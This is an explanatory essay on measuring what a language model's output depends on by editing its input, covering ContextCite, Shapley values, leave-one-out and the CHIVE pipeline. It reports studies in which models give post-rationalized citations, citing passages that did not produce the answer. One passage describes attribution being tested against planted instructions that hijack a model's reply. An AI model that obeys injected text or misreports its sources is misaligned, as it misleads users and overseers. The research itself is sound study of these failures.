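# What changing a language model's input shows about the text it depends on, and what it leaves unknown about the model's internal computation

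## Two questions about a model's output

Large language models are computer programs that continue a text, one small piece at a time. People often paste an article into one, type a question under it and read the reply. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) studied a case in which Llama-3-8B, a small open model from Meta, was given a 98-sentence article and a question about the weather in Antarctica. Someone reading the reply might ask which of the 98 sentences it came from and how the model worked it out.

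Two questions about a model's reply are easy to confuse. The first is which sentence in the input the reply came from. This is a question about dependence, meaning whether the reply would have been different if that sentence had been changed or removed. The second is how the model worked out the reply, which is a question about internal computation, meaning what the program did with the sentence to produce the reply. Cohen-Wang and colleagues studied dependence. They deleted sentences, measured how the probability of the reply changed, and found two sentences that seemed to account for most of the change. They did not have to look inside the program.

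### What a language model computes

A model processes text as *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. The *context* is all the text the model has received before it produces the output under study, including instructions, documents and earlier turns of a conversation. The model uses the context to compute the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. A simple, separate procedure then picks one token, either by drawing at random according to the probabilities (*sampling*) or by always taking the most likely one (*greedy decoding*). It adds that token to the end of the text and runs the model again. Under sampling, the same article and question can yield different replies on different runs, so researchers usually measure probabilities, or count results over many replies, before concluding that anything has changed.

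The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. With x for the context and y₁, y₂ and so on for the tokens of the reply:

p(y₁ … y_T | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(y_T | x, y₁ … y_T₋₁)

Suppose a reply has three tokens, with probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8. The probability of the whole reply is their product, 0.36. This product is tiny for replies of ordinary length, so researchers take its logarithm, the *log-probability*, which turns the product into a sum. In this example, the log-probability is about −1.02. If someone deletes a sentence from the article and the probability of the same reply falls to 0.018, the log-probability falls to about −4.02. A drop of 3 means the reply is about twenty times less likely.

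In the formula, every token of the reply becomes part of the input for the next token, which complicates attribution. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, gives the example of a model that translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". The three French words before "noir" help to predict it, since an adjective is likely to follow them, but its meaning comes from "black". Nguyen ran a standard scoring method on a model's answers to 120 questions and found that the model's own earlier tokens received 29% of the total score, against 25% for the question. Concluding from such scores that the prompt hardly mattered is a mistake, which Nguyen calls the self-attribution fallacy. The scores measure how the earlier tokens affect the prediction of one token when all of them are already in place, not how the prompt influences the whole reply.

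A language model is internally a stack of *layers*. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) write the stack as a⁽ˡ⁾ = f⁽ˡ⁾(a⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾), which means that layer l applies its function f to the numbers a that the layer below produced. The last layer produces the output. These numbers are the model's *activations*, and the model computes them anew for every context. The functions contain the model's *weights*, which were set during training. The *internal computation* is the whole sequence of activations and operations between context and output. A *mechanistic explanation* describes that sequence by naming its intermediate quantities and how each affects the next.

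A toy circuit from Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, illustrates the idea of an intermediate quantity. The circuit has four inputs, each 0 or 1. One gate yields 1 if inputs 1 and 2 match, another does the same for inputs 3 and 4, and a last gate yields 1 if those two results match. To explain this circuit, we name the two intermediate results and say what would happen if someone forced one of them to a chosen value. For instance, if the result for inputs 3 and 4 is held at 1, the output equals the result for inputs 1 and 2. In Geiger and colleagues' general account, a system implements an algorithm if its states map onto the algorithm's states in such a way that forcing a value in the system has the same effect as the matching change in the algorithm. The same standard applies to a network with billions of weights, though such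 a network is much harder to analyze.

### Why dependence takes an intervention

An *input intervention* is a deliberate change to the context, made without changing the model, to see how the output changes. An output has a *dependence* on a piece of text if changing that text in a stated way would change the output or its probability. "The reply depends on sentence 12" is shorthand, and Nguyen lists what a full version would contain: the quantity measured, what stays fixed, the output in question, the process by which the model generates it, and the parts of the input that can receive credit. Without these details, two researchers can get different results for sentence 12 and both be right.

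After changing the input, researchers often have to choose between computing the original reply's new probability and letting the model write a new reply. Suppose that, without sentence 12, the model gives the same fact in other words. The log-probability of the original reply drops because its wording has become less likely, but the new reply leaves nothing out. Both measurements are valid, since one tests whether the original wording became less likely and the other tests whether the model still gives the fact.

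A reply can closely resemble a sentence in the article even if the model did not take it from there. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) illustrate this in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* with a question about the capital of Germany. The model has a document that names Berlin, and it replies "Berlin" with a citation to that document. The same text could have been produced in two ways. The model may have taken the answer from the document, or it may have produced the answer from its *parametric knowledge* (what a model can produce from its trained weights without finding it in the context) and then cited the nearest matching document, which Wallat and colleagues call post-rationalization.

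This is a common-cause problem. Joshi and colleagues note that a correlation between A and B is equally consistent with A causing B and with a third thing causing both. In the Berlin case, the third thing is the fact itself, which appears in the document and appeared many times in the training text. An intervention distinguishes the two explanations because the experimenter alone decides what the document contains. The experimenter runs the model on the original context, then again with the document altered or removed, keeping everything else the same. Any difference in the probabilities then comes from that change.

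Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, applied this logic to citations. They gave a 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, five passages per question and told it to cite one passage after every sentence. When asked who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*, the model named Heath Ledger and cited the article about him. Khan and Bhuyan then copied four words from the answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", onto the end of a plot summary of a Batman cartoon and ran the model again. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary, even though the Ledger article was still there. For questions from the Natural Questions dataset, the citation moved in this way for 52 of 371 cited claims (14%). The share was 9% and 15% on two other datasets drawn from Wikipedia, and 3% on one drawn from the web.

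So the citation can depend on four stray words. The experiment shows less about where the answer came from. It almost certainly didn't come from the cartoon passage, since the model gave the same answer before the words were added. But we won't know whether it came from the Ledger article or from training until someone tests the model without the article.

Khan and Bhuyan also show how an intervention can mislead without a comparison run. In one variant, they planted the four words in a passage that the model already cited for another sentence of its answer. The model cited that passage in 58 of 69 cases with the planted words and in all 69 without them, as the rule for choosing passages guaranteed. If anything, the planting reduced citations, though the 58 cases alone would look like overwhelming evidence of post-rationalization. Wallat and colleagues had earlier reported up to 57% unfaithful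 citations, using a much larger model and no such comparison run. They counted only replies in which the planted words reappeared, but Khan and Bhuyan found that those words reappear in 60 to 74% of replies even when nobody has planted them. I would not treat the 57% and the 14% as measures of the same thing.

One way to find out where a model's answer came from is to ask the model. *Context or Knowledge* (Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues, 2026) tested, in four models, what such a report depends on. A model stores activations for the text it has already processed so that it need not process that text again. After the model had answered, and before they asked about the source, the researchers changed or removed the stored activations for the document. The report never changed. They then moved the stored activations for the question and answer from one run into another run with the same question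 and the same answer, and every report they could test followed the transplanted activations. The report therefore depends on what the model stored while it processed the question and answer, and not on rereading the document. The stored information may well be accurate, but the report is itself an output of the model and needs explaining like any other.

### Text that causes a statement and text that supports it

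A citation usually points readers to text that supports a claim. Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, call the search for such text *corroborative attribution*. They distinguish it from *contributive attribution*, the search for text that led the model to produce the statement. If a model gives the moon's diameter as 3,475 kilometres, any reliable astronomy page with that figure corroborates it, even if the model never received the page in any form. Finding such a page does little to explain why the model wrote the number. Worledge and colleagues used the term "contributive" for training documents, and Cohen-Wang and colleagues extended it to text in the model's context.

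The text that causes a claim may not support it, and the difference is clearest when a reply misstates its source. Suppose the Antarctic article contains the sentence "Winter temperatures average −60 °C in the interior and −20 °C on the coast", and the model replies that the interior averages −20 °C. If deleting the sentence removes the wrong figure from the reply, then the sentence caused the claim even though it contradicts it. A search for causes would find this sentence, which the reader needs to check, but a search for supporting text would find nothing.

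Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) report a case of this in *Would this change your answer?*. They asked Google's model Gemma-3-27B to explain code that defines a function, randomNum(max, min). The function picks a random whole number from 0 up to but not including max, then adds min, so randomNum(10, 2) returns a number from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9, and it misstated the range in 26 of 30 replies. When the researchers renamed the parameters a and b, which doesn't change what the function does, only 1 reply in 30 had the error. The names "max" and "min" had therefore contributed to the error.

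Wallat and colleagues define a citation as faithful only if the cited document is among those the model received, supports the statement, and had a causal effect on it. We can check the first two conditions by reading, but the third requires an experiment.

### The steps, and the training behind them

The renaming experiment gives good evidence of which text mattered, but it doesn't show what steps the network took. Gemma might go by the names and never compute the sum, or it might compute the sum, and a stronger association with the words "max" and "min" might then override the result. Karvonen and colleagues define an explanation as a claim about behaviour that prompt edits can test, and they expressly exclude the internal computation and the training data that produced the behaviour.

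A third question is why training produced a model that makes mistakes with these names. Perhaps the training text contained many functions in which "max" and "min" really were the limits of the range. Editing the prompt could not settle this, because training is over before anyone writes a prompt.

Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, give each question its own kind of score. Feature attribution scores the parts of the input, component attribution the parts of the network, and data attribution the examples in the training set. They argue that the three fields use much the same techniques. The simplest is to change something and see how the output changes. To learn which text mattered, a researcher edits the context and reruns the model. To learn which internal steps produced the output, the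 researcher has to change something inside the network, for example by activation patching, which replaces an activation in one run with the activation from another. The direct way to measure a training example's influence is to remove it from the training set and retrain the model, which is prohibitively expensive for a large model.

Because the techniques look alike, a score from one field can be mistaken for an answer to a question from another. Bau Lab's *Week 7*, a course page on attribution, tells students that input attribution shows what the model used but not how the network processed it.

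The thesis to test is stricter than that warning. An input intervention can show that an output depends on a piece of text, for one model, in one context, under one kind of change. It does not show which internal steps turned that text into the output, because different computations can produce the same dependence. Either half could be wrong. Edits might have such erratic effects that nobody can say with confidence what an output depends on. Or a large enough set of edits might rule out all but one plausible computation, in which case input experiments would reveal more about the model's internal computation than the thesis allows.

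## Experiments that delete parts of the context

The simplest edit to a context is to take part of it out. Suppose a model has written a response R to a question Q about an article C. Split the article into *sources*, which can be paragraphs, sentences or even single words. Compute the log-probability of R with the whole article in place, then delete source i, keep everything else, and compute the log-probability of R again. The difference is the *leave-one-out score*:

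LOO(i) = log p(R | C, Q) − log p(R | C without source i, Q)

In the earlier example, deleting a sentence lowered the log-probability by 3, so that sentence has a score of 3. A negative score means that deleting the source made the response more likely. The formula can also measure a source's effect on a single sentence of the response. The model's preceding sentences then stay in the input unchanged, so the score leaves out any influence the source had through them.

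Leave-one-out has two drawbacks. It needs one run of the model per source, which takes a lot of computation for long texts. Cohen-Wang and colleagues' test texts included Wikipedia articles that averaged 166 sentences, the longest of which had 872. Leave-one-out also removes only one source at a time, so it can miss the combined effect of several sources.

### Random deletions and a linear fit

Cohen-Wang and colleagues gave the problem its current form under the name *context attribution*. The task is to score each source in the context by how much it contributed to a given response. They evaluate the scores by deleting sources, since removing a high-scoring source should change the response's probability more than removing a low-scoring one. Their method, ContextCite, deletes many sources at once.

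For each run, a coin flip decides whether each sentence stays, so about half of the article remains. The model then computes the probability p of the original response, given the sentences that are left. ContextCite then converts p to log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), so that 0.9 becomes 2.2, 0.5 becomes 0 and 0.1 becomes −2.2. A probability has to stay between 0 and 1, but log-odds can take any value, and so can the sum of weights that ContextCite fits to them after a few dozen runs:

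log-odds of R ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d

Here vᵢ is 1 in runs that kept sentence i and 0 in runs without it, and the weight wᵢ is the sentence's score. The score estimates how much the sentence raises the log-odds, on average, when about half of the other sentences are missing. Leave-one-out measures the effect only when all the other sentences are present, so the two methods can give the same sentence different scores and both be correct.

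ContextCite scored the 98 sentences of the Antarctic article with only 32 runs. Ordinary regression can't find 98 weights from 32 results, because infinitely many sets of weights would fit perfectly. ContextCite therefore uses LASSO, a form of regression that penalises large weights and sets most of them to exactly zero. This works only if few sentences matter. Cohen-Wang and colleagues checked this by deleting sentences one by one and counting those that changed a statement's probability by a factor of two or more. The count was often small, even for long articles. When k sentences out of d matter, the number of runs needed grows in proportion to k × log d, so doubling the length of an article adds only a few runs.

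In the Antarctic example, the measured log-odds fell into four clusters, depending on whether a run contained both important sentences, only the first, only the second, or neither. Removing both changed the log-odds by about the sum of the changes from removing each one alone. A linear formula fits such a case well, but it fits others less well, such as the two-document example below.

### How well the scores predict deletions

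Cohen-Wang and colleagues evaluate a set of scores with two measures. The *top-k log-probability drop* is how much the response's log-probability falls when the k highest-scoring sources are deleted together. The *linear datamodeling score* measures how well the scores predict the effects of new random deletions. For each deletion, the experimenter adds up the scores of the remaining sources, then computes the rank correlation between these sums and the response's actual probabilities across all the deletions. A value of 1 means that the sums rank the deletions in the same order as the probabilities do.

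The ContextCite paper compares its method with leave-one-out and three methods that need less computation, on up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets, two of questions and one of news summaries. These three methods score a sentence by its similarity in meaning to the response, by the gradient (how sensitive the response's probability is to tiny changes in the input numbers), or by the network's *attention weights*, which govern how much each position in the text draws on each other position. With 32 runs, ContextCite matched or beat the alternatives for both Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, a small model from Microsoft. No method can beat leave-one-out on the top-1 drop, because it tries every single deletion and finds the most damaging one. Attention weights came close to ContextCite for Llama-3-8B but did quite poorly for Phi-3-mini, so they are not a reliable substitute for deletion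 experiments.

ContextCite learns its scores by deleting parts of the context, and both metrics also test it with deletions. Its good results therefore show that the scores predict the effects of further deletions. This is enough to support a claim that the model's output depends on part of the context, as long as the claim is about what happens when that part is deleted.

In another test, the experimenters hijacked the model's reply by inserting an instruction or a computer-optimised string into an article, then checked whether the inserted text got the highest score. The paper's main text reports that it did more than 95% of the time. The appendix gives 90% for 20 handwritten instructions to Phi-3-mini, 85% for 22 optimised strings that worked on the same model, and 99% (90 of 91) for successful attacks on Llama-3-8B. The 95% figure is consistent with pooling the three sets, of which the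 Llama set is by far the largest.

Some of the misses reflect flaws in the test more than in ContextCite. In one case, Phi-3-mini was given a planted instruction to talk about 10-ball, a form of pool, in an answer about a Japanese pool player. The model wrote a mostly ordinary answer that mentioned 10-ball. Since most of the answer still came from the article, the planted sentence was among the top three sources but wasn't the top one. In another case, the model refused to summarise an article about Tupper Lake, New York. ContextCite gave the top score to a sentence about a protester who set himself on fire, not to the planted string. Cohen-Wang and colleagues note that the model refuses to discuss that subject even without the string, so ContextCite may well have been right about the cause, although its answer was counted as a miss.

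### Redundancy and interaction

Low scores are harder to interpret than high ones. Llama-3-8B read an article about Robert Askin, an Australian politician, and answered that he represented the Liberal Party. The article's opening lines state this, but the highest ContextCite score for any sentence was 0.04. When ContextCite was applied to a sentence from a summary of a news story about a gambling firm, the highest score was 34. The score of 0.04 is compatible with two explanations. The model may have learned Askin's party in training and would have given the same answer without the article. Or the article may have made the party clear in so many places that random deletion nearly always left at least one of them in place.

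In a smaller example of the problem, a context holds two documents, A and B, and the model gives an answer with the probabilities below. In the first column, either document is enough to produce the answer, and in the second, the model needs both. The scores are differences in probability rather than log-probability, to keep the numbers simple.

| | Either is enough | Both are needed |
|---|---|---|
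| Probability with neither document | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Probability with one document | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Probability with both documents | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Leave-one-out score of A and of B | 0 and 0 | 0.8 and 0.8 |
| Shapley value of A and of B | 0.4 and 0.4 | 0.4 and 0.4 |

If either document A or document B is enough for the model to produce the same output, deleting only one changes nothing because the other is still there. Leave-one-out therefore gives both a score of zero, although deleting the pair would cut the output's probability from 0.9 to 0.1. A zero score shows only that the model doesn't need that source while all the others are present, not that the source is irrelevant.

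The *Shapley value*, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain among the players, avoids this. Patel, Zhou and Fanti (2025), in *MAXSHAPLEY*, state it as an average over orders of arrival. Imagine adding the sources to an empty context one at a time, and write U(S) for the probability of the answer when the context holds the set of sources S:

Shapley(i) = average over all orders of [U(sources before i, and i) − U(sources before i)]

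Two documents can be added in two orders. If either document is enough, the first one added raises the probability by 0.8 and the second adds nothing, so each document's Shapley value, its average over the two orders, is 0.4. If both are necessary, the first adds nothing and the second adds 0.8, so the average is again 0.4. Shapley values always add up to the total effect of the sources, which is 0.8 here, but leave-one-out scores may not. They add up to 0 when either document is enough and 1.6 when both are necessary.

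But the Shapley values are the same in both columns. From the two scores of 0.4 alone, a reader couldn't tell whether deleting document A would leave the answer unchanged or destroy it. ContextCite has the same weakness. A plain linear fit to the four possible runs, without the LASSO penalty, gives each document a weight of 2.2 in either case. The two cases differ only in the constant b and in the errors of the fit. If either document is enough, for instance, the fitted formula predicts a probability of 0.75 with one document, but the true value is 0.9. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest checking the predictions against a few held-out deletions before trusting the scores. This takes little compute and would often catch the problem.

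One can also measure the interaction directly by taking the probability with both documents, subtracting the probability with A alone and with B alone, and adding back the probability with neither. The result is −0.8 when the documents duplicate each other and +0.8 when they depend on each other. A single score per source does not record this interaction. Interactions are also hard to measure for a long text, because 98 sentences form 4,753 pairs and 152,096 triples.

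Redundancy also lowers individual Shapley values. If ten documents contain the same fact and any one is enough, each gets 0.08, which looks negligible. If the experimenter treats the ten as one source, that source gets 0.8. So whether a fact appears to matter can depend on how the experimenter divides the context.

There is some evidence that low-scoring sentences together affect a model's answers, even if each has little effect alone. Cohen-Wang and colleagues had Llama-3-8B answer two sets of questions, then answer them again with only the highest-scoring sentences from the context. Accuracy rose on average, whereas the answers would have stayed the same if the discarded sentences had no combined effect. The model had probably found the right sentences the first time but misread some of them among the less relevant text.

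The complete table of four probabilities doesn't determine the network's internal steps. When either document is enough, one network might copy the answer from the document that comes first and use the other only if the first is missing. Another might combine evidence from both, with no further increase in the answer's probability once it has enough. Both networks would produce the same four probabilities. The Shapley value would therefore split the credit equally between the documents even for the first network, which doesn't use the second document when both are present.

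### Shapley values without rerunning the model

An exact Shapley value requires the probability of the answer under every subset of the sources. For 98 sentences, that is 2⁹⁸ subsets, or about 3 × 10²⁹ runs of the language model. Some recent methods keep the Shapley formula but replace the model with something easier to compute.

*TokenShapley* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses Shapley values to score individual tokens in the context. For every context token, it stores the token and a numerical summary of the words before it. To attribute one token of the response, it summarises the question and the response so far, finds the stored entries most similar to that summary, and predicts the next token by a vote among them. The Shapley values divide up credit for whether the vote yields the token that the model wrote. An existing algorithm computes exact Shapley values for this kind of vote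 in time that grows with the square of the number of tokens, rather than exponentially.

The language model never runs on a shortened context, so these are exact Shapley values of the vote, not of the model. In the formula for the vote, a context token can receive positive credit only if it is identical to the response token. In the randomNum example from the previous section, the parameter names "max" and "min" helped cause the wrong upper limit of 9. TokenShapley could not give either name positive credit for that "9", although it could credit another "9" if the code contained one.

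TokenShapley's results suggest that it is good at finding where a word appears in the context, which is often, but not always, the text that the model depended on. On QuoteSum, a dataset in which people marked the passage behind each short answer, Xiao and colleagues used it to find the right passage 92.5% of the time with a Llama-3 model, against 83.9% for a method that compares the network's activations for the context and the response. On news summaries, deleting TokenShapley's top sentences lowered the log-probability by 1.01, while deleting ContextCite's, chosen with 64 runs, lowered it by 1.38.

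Patel and colleagues replace the model in another way, to divide payments among the websites behind an AI search engine's answer. A second language model lists the answer's key points and rates how well each document supports each point, and simple arithmetic then turns the ratings into Shapley values. This uses less than 6% of the tokens needed to rerun the model on every subset of documents and grade the answers. A document can earn full credit for supporting a point even if the answering model made no use of it, so the scores are corroborative, in the terms of the previous section, and don't measure what the answer depended on. They may still be fair to publishers.

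### How few runs can be enough

In *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026) prove that, under one assumption, leave-one-out can be done with a number of runs that does not grow with the length of the prompt.

They begin by making deletion gradual. Each token gets a dial wᵢ that runs from 0 (fully present) to 1 (deleted). Turning the dial up reduces the attention to that token from the rest of the text in every layer of the network. φ(w) is the measured quantity, such as the log-probability of the response, when the dials are set to w. Setting dial i to 1 and the rest to 0 gives the measurement with token i deleted, which Liaw and colleagues call the token's LOO value. Subtracting this value from the measurement on the full prompt gives the leave-one-out score defined above.

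Near the full prompt, φ can be written as a power series: a constant, then terms with one dial each, then terms that multiply two dials, then three, and so on. For two documents of which either is enough, a function that fits the table is φ = 0.9 − 0.8 × w₁ × w₂, which falls only when both dials are up. Let T⁽ʳ⁾ stand for all the coefficients of the terms that multiply r dials, and ‖T⁽ʳ⁾‖ for the square root of the sum of their squares. The assumption, called *stability*, is that

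‖T⁽ʳ⁾‖ ≤ α(B) / Bʳ for every r ≥ 1 and every B > 0

where α(B) doesn't grow with the length of the prompt. The proof only needs this for B = 4, so that the bound shrinks by a factor of four with each order. In words, effects that involve many tokens at once must be small in total.

If φ is stable, the algorithm estimates the LOO values of all n tokens to within an error proportional to ε, with probability 0.99, and the number of model evaluations it needs is at most of order

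√(log(1/ε)) / ε

or n, if that is smaller. The one-dial terms come exactly from the gradient, which a single backward pass through the network supplies for all tokens. For the higher terms, the algorithm picks a random direction in which to turn all the dials together and computes how the gradient changes along it. Each such calculation carries a little information about every token, and averaging over many random directions separates them. The algorithm then identifies the tokens whose estimates look too noisy and deletes those one by one, to get exact values. An earlier technique, devised for training data and adapted to prompts, needs a number of evaluations that grows with 1/ε² and with the logarithm of n.

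Liaw and colleagues also prove that no method limited to evaluating φ, its gradient and the gradient's derivatives along chosen directions can do better by more than a constant factor. A method that examined the network's weights in some other way might need fewer evaluations.

The algorithm has not yet been shown to save computation in practice. The constants in the proof give about 19,500 evaluations for an ε of 1/16 and a 1% chance of failure, so the guarantee would save nothing on a prompt of fewer than about 19,500 tokens. Each evaluation also takes more computation than an ordinary run. The constants in such proofs are usually larger than necessary, and the algorithm may do much better in practice, but the published test is too small to show whether it does. The test used Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model, and a prompt with twelve short news items, of which only the seventh answered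 the question. Liaw and colleagues call their experiments "extremely minimal" and say that deleting the twelve items one by one may be faster.

The test of the stability assumption was also easy. They handled the seventh item separately, by exact deletion, and kept it in the prompt while they studied the other eleven. The estimated size of the coefficients for those eleven fell over the first four orders, but the items had nothing to do with the question, so there was little reason to expect strong interactions among them. A prompt with several documents that duplicate or complete one another would be a harder test.

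Even if the algorithm estimated leave-one-out scores perfectly, it would miss the redundancy between the two duplicate documents. Leave-one-out makes only one of w₁ and w₂ nonzero at a time, so the product w₁ × w₂ is zero and the term that represents the redundancy drops out. The algorithm would therefore correctly report a leave-one-out score of zero for each document.

### What takes the place of the deleted text

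Text can be removed from the context in several ways. Cohen-Wang and colleagues delete a sentence and close the gap, so the text after it moves up. The dials of Liaw and colleagues keep the remaining tokens at their original positions and leave the deleted tokens' positions empty. An experimenter can also put a placeholder or different text in the space. For example, the invented sentence about Antarctic winters in the previous section put the interior at −60 °C. Deleting it tests what the model does without the information. Replacing it with a placeholder tests what the model does when something is visibly missing. Changing −60 to −40 tests whether the reply follows the number. A model that had learned the true figure in training might give the same reply after the deletion and still report −40 after the number is changed.

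Deleting a sentence can also change the meaning of the text that remains. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco." Without the middle sentence, "He" refers to John, so the context now contains the false statement that John sometimes visits San Francisco. If the model's answer changes, the change counts toward the score of the deleted sentence, even though the new meaning of "He" may have caused it.

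A more general worry is that text with parts deleted is unlike the model's training data, and that the model may be reacting to this oddness. *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh, 2024) measured how odd such inputs are to Gemma-2b, a small model from Google. The paper used an attribution method to select the most important 10 to 50% of the tokens in film reviews, then replaced those tokens in several ways. It counted an altered review as abnormal if the model assigned it a lower likelihood than 99% of the original reviews. The paper tested two versions of the model, one trained to classify the reviews and a general-purpose one trained to follow instructions. The ranges below cover three attribution methods.

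| What replaces the important tokens | Abnormal inputs, model trained on the task | Abnormal inputs, general-purpose model |
|---|---|---|
| Fluent text from an editing model | 0.4–2.0% | 1.3–10.9% |
| Nothing (deletion) | 0.3–2.3% | 19.9–81.4% |
| A placeholder for an unknown word | 0.6–1.8% | 97.3–99.8% |
| A placeholder for a masked word | 0.0–0.5% | 93.3–98.5% |
| The same tokens, with attention to them set to zero | 0.0–0.1% | 62.6–80.9% |

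Almost every input with placeholders was abnormal for the general-purpose model, the kind most people use, and so were many inputs with deletions. The way Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh changed the text also affected their rankings of attribution methods, which they based on how much of a review had to change before the model's classification flipped. With the general-purpose model, the rankings agreed well when different editing models supplied fluent replacements, but poorly when the researchers used deletion, placeholders or zeroed attention.

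These percentages don't carry over directly to ContextCite. Removing half the words from a review leaves gibberish, but removing whole sentences from an article leaves grammatical, if sometimes disjointed, text. An abnormal input also doesn't prove that the measured effect is spurious. A comparison run helps, as it did with the planted citations in the previous section. The experimenter deletes an equally long passage that has no bearing on the answer and measures how far the probability falls. If it falls about as far as it did in the original run, that run probably measured the damage done by deleting text rather than the importance of the passage.

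As a remedy, Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh propose changing the important words while keeping the text fluent. They trained editing models to fill blanks in a review so that it fits a chosen verdict. They then blanked the 10% of tokens that an attribution method ranked highest and had the editing model fill them in to suit the opposite verdict. They raised this share in steps, up to 50%, until the verdict of the model being tested changed. An attribution method does well if few tokens need to change. On film reviews with the general-purpose model, about 41% of tokens had to change on average when they were ranked by the effect of erasing each one, compared with about 45% when they were chosen at random. On a set of news articles, no method consistently beat random choice.

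Fluent replacement avoids leaving gaps in the text, but it adds new information. If the editor changes "a superb cast" to "a dreadful cast" and the verdict flips, the addition of "dreadful" may have contributed as much as the loss of "superb". The experiment shows that the verdict depends on the word in that position, but not what the verdict would have been if the position were empty, which is what deletion tests. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh also warn that an editor may find words that flip the verdict because of some quirk of the classifier. They tested only classification, where the output is one of a few labels.

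## Experiments that reword the prompt and measure a behaviour again

Many behaviours that people want to explain can appear in different wordings, rather than as a label or a fixed reply. Gemma, for example, can misstate the range of the function randomNum in any number of wordings, so the probability of one particular wrong reply is a poor guide to how often it makes the mistake. Scoring the original reply would also mislead when an experiment renames "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". That reply uses the old names, so it would become very unlikely even if the model still got the range wrong.

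Researchers therefore measure such a behaviour as a rate. They settle on a yes-or-no question about a reply, such as whether it misstates the range. They have the model write many fresh replies to the same prompt, which is called *resampling*, and count the replies for which the answer is yes. Then they edit the prompt and do the same again:

effect of the edit = share of yes answers after it − share of yes answers before it

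Gemma made the mistake in 26 of 30 replies with the original names and in 1 of 30 with the new ones, so the effect is −83 percentage points. Both rates come from samples, so some difference would usually appear even if the edit did nothing. With 30 replies on each side, the standard error of the difference is at most 13 points, so chance could easily explain a difference of 10 points but not one of 83.

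### How CHIVE finds and tests behaviours

Karvonen and colleagues built CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), a pipeline for running many such experiments, with language models carrying out most of the steps.

First, the model under study writes 30 responses to each of several thousand prompts. Most of the prompts come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and chatbots.

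Next, an investigator model, usually Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, reads the responses for unexpected behaviour. It rates how unexpected each behaviour is from 1 to 5, and pursues those rated at least 3 that occur in at least 30% of the responses. It also writes the yes-or-no question that defines the behaviour. This question then stays fixed, so that the investigator can't adjust the definition until the results fit its explanation.

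The investigator then tries 5 to 15 edits to the prompt, some to test its favoured explanation and others to test rival explanations. After each edit, the model under study writes 30 new responses, and a separate model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, answers the fixed question for each one.

Finally, a judge scores from 1 to 10 how well the experiments support the investigator's explanation. For their evaluation data, Karvonen and colleagues averaged five scores per investigation and kept those with an average of at least 8. The judge also checks that the question captures the behaviour and that each edit changed what the investigator reported. But the judge is a fresh run of the same model as the investigator, so the two may well miss the same problems. A complete investigation costs about two dollars.

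### The randomNum investigation

The investigator tried other edits to Gemma's prompt besides renaming both parameters. The table gives the results that Karvonen and colleagues report for this case.

| Version of the prompt | Replies with the error | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Original, with "max" and "min" | 87% | |
| Both renamed, to "a" and "b" | 3% | −83 |
| Both renamed, to "multiplier" and "offset" | 10% | −77 |
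| Both renamed, to "range" and "offset" | 20% | −67 |
| Both renamed, to "upper" and "lower" | 57% | −30 |
| Only "max" renamed, to "a" | 17% | −70 |
| Only "min" renamed, to "offset" | 7% | −80 |
| Function shown without the rest of the script | 93% | +7 |
| Comment added that explains both parameters | 73% | −13 |
| Request to find bugs | 43% | −43 |

The error is common when the names suggest the two ends of a range and rare when they don't. It also seems to depend on both names, since renaming either one removes most of the errors and renaming the other as well makes little further difference. The two documents in the previous section that the model needed together showed the same pattern. The separate effects of the two renamings add up to 150 percentage points, but the error rate started at 87%, so renaming both could not lower it by that much.

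The numbers depend on the fixed question. Sonnet was to answer "no" both when a reply gave the right range and when it didn't summarise the range at all, but the investigator's report treats the "no" answers after renaming as correct ranges. That is probably harmless for the renamings, but some of the drop after the request to find bugs may come from replies that list bugs and never mention the range. The question also refers to the parameter "max" by name, so a grader that applied it literally might miss the same error in a reply about "a" and "b". The 57% for "upper" and "lower" makes this less likely, because Sonnet evidently recognised the error under other names.

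### How edits become labelled claims

Karvonen and colleagues take up to four claims from each investigation. Each claim is that a certain edit changes how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. They label a claim true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15. They discard results in between, where sampling noise could easily put a claim on the wrong side of the 30-point threshold. By this rule, the claim about renaming to "a" and "b" is true, the claim about showing the function alone is false, and the change to "upper" and "lower" yields no claim.

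A label of "false" means only that the experiment found no large effect. The explanatory comment lowered the error rate by 13 points, a change small enough to be labelled "false". With so few replies, a 95% interval for that change runs from a drop of about 33 points to a rise of about 7, so the comment may have helped a lot or not at all.

Anyone can check the labels by rerunning an edit and counting again, so they don't depend on the investigator's judgement. Karvonen and colleagues use them to test interpretability tools and to train models to predict their own behaviour. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) later adapted the pipeline to produce training data.

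Karvonen and colleagues filter out *confounded* edits, which change several things at once and so don't show which change moved the rate. This happens when the investigator tests several factors together, or when it accidentally alters something else while rewriting a long conversation. A model compares the prompts before and after each edit, without seeing the results, and flags any edit with more than one change. About 10% of the claims fail this test.

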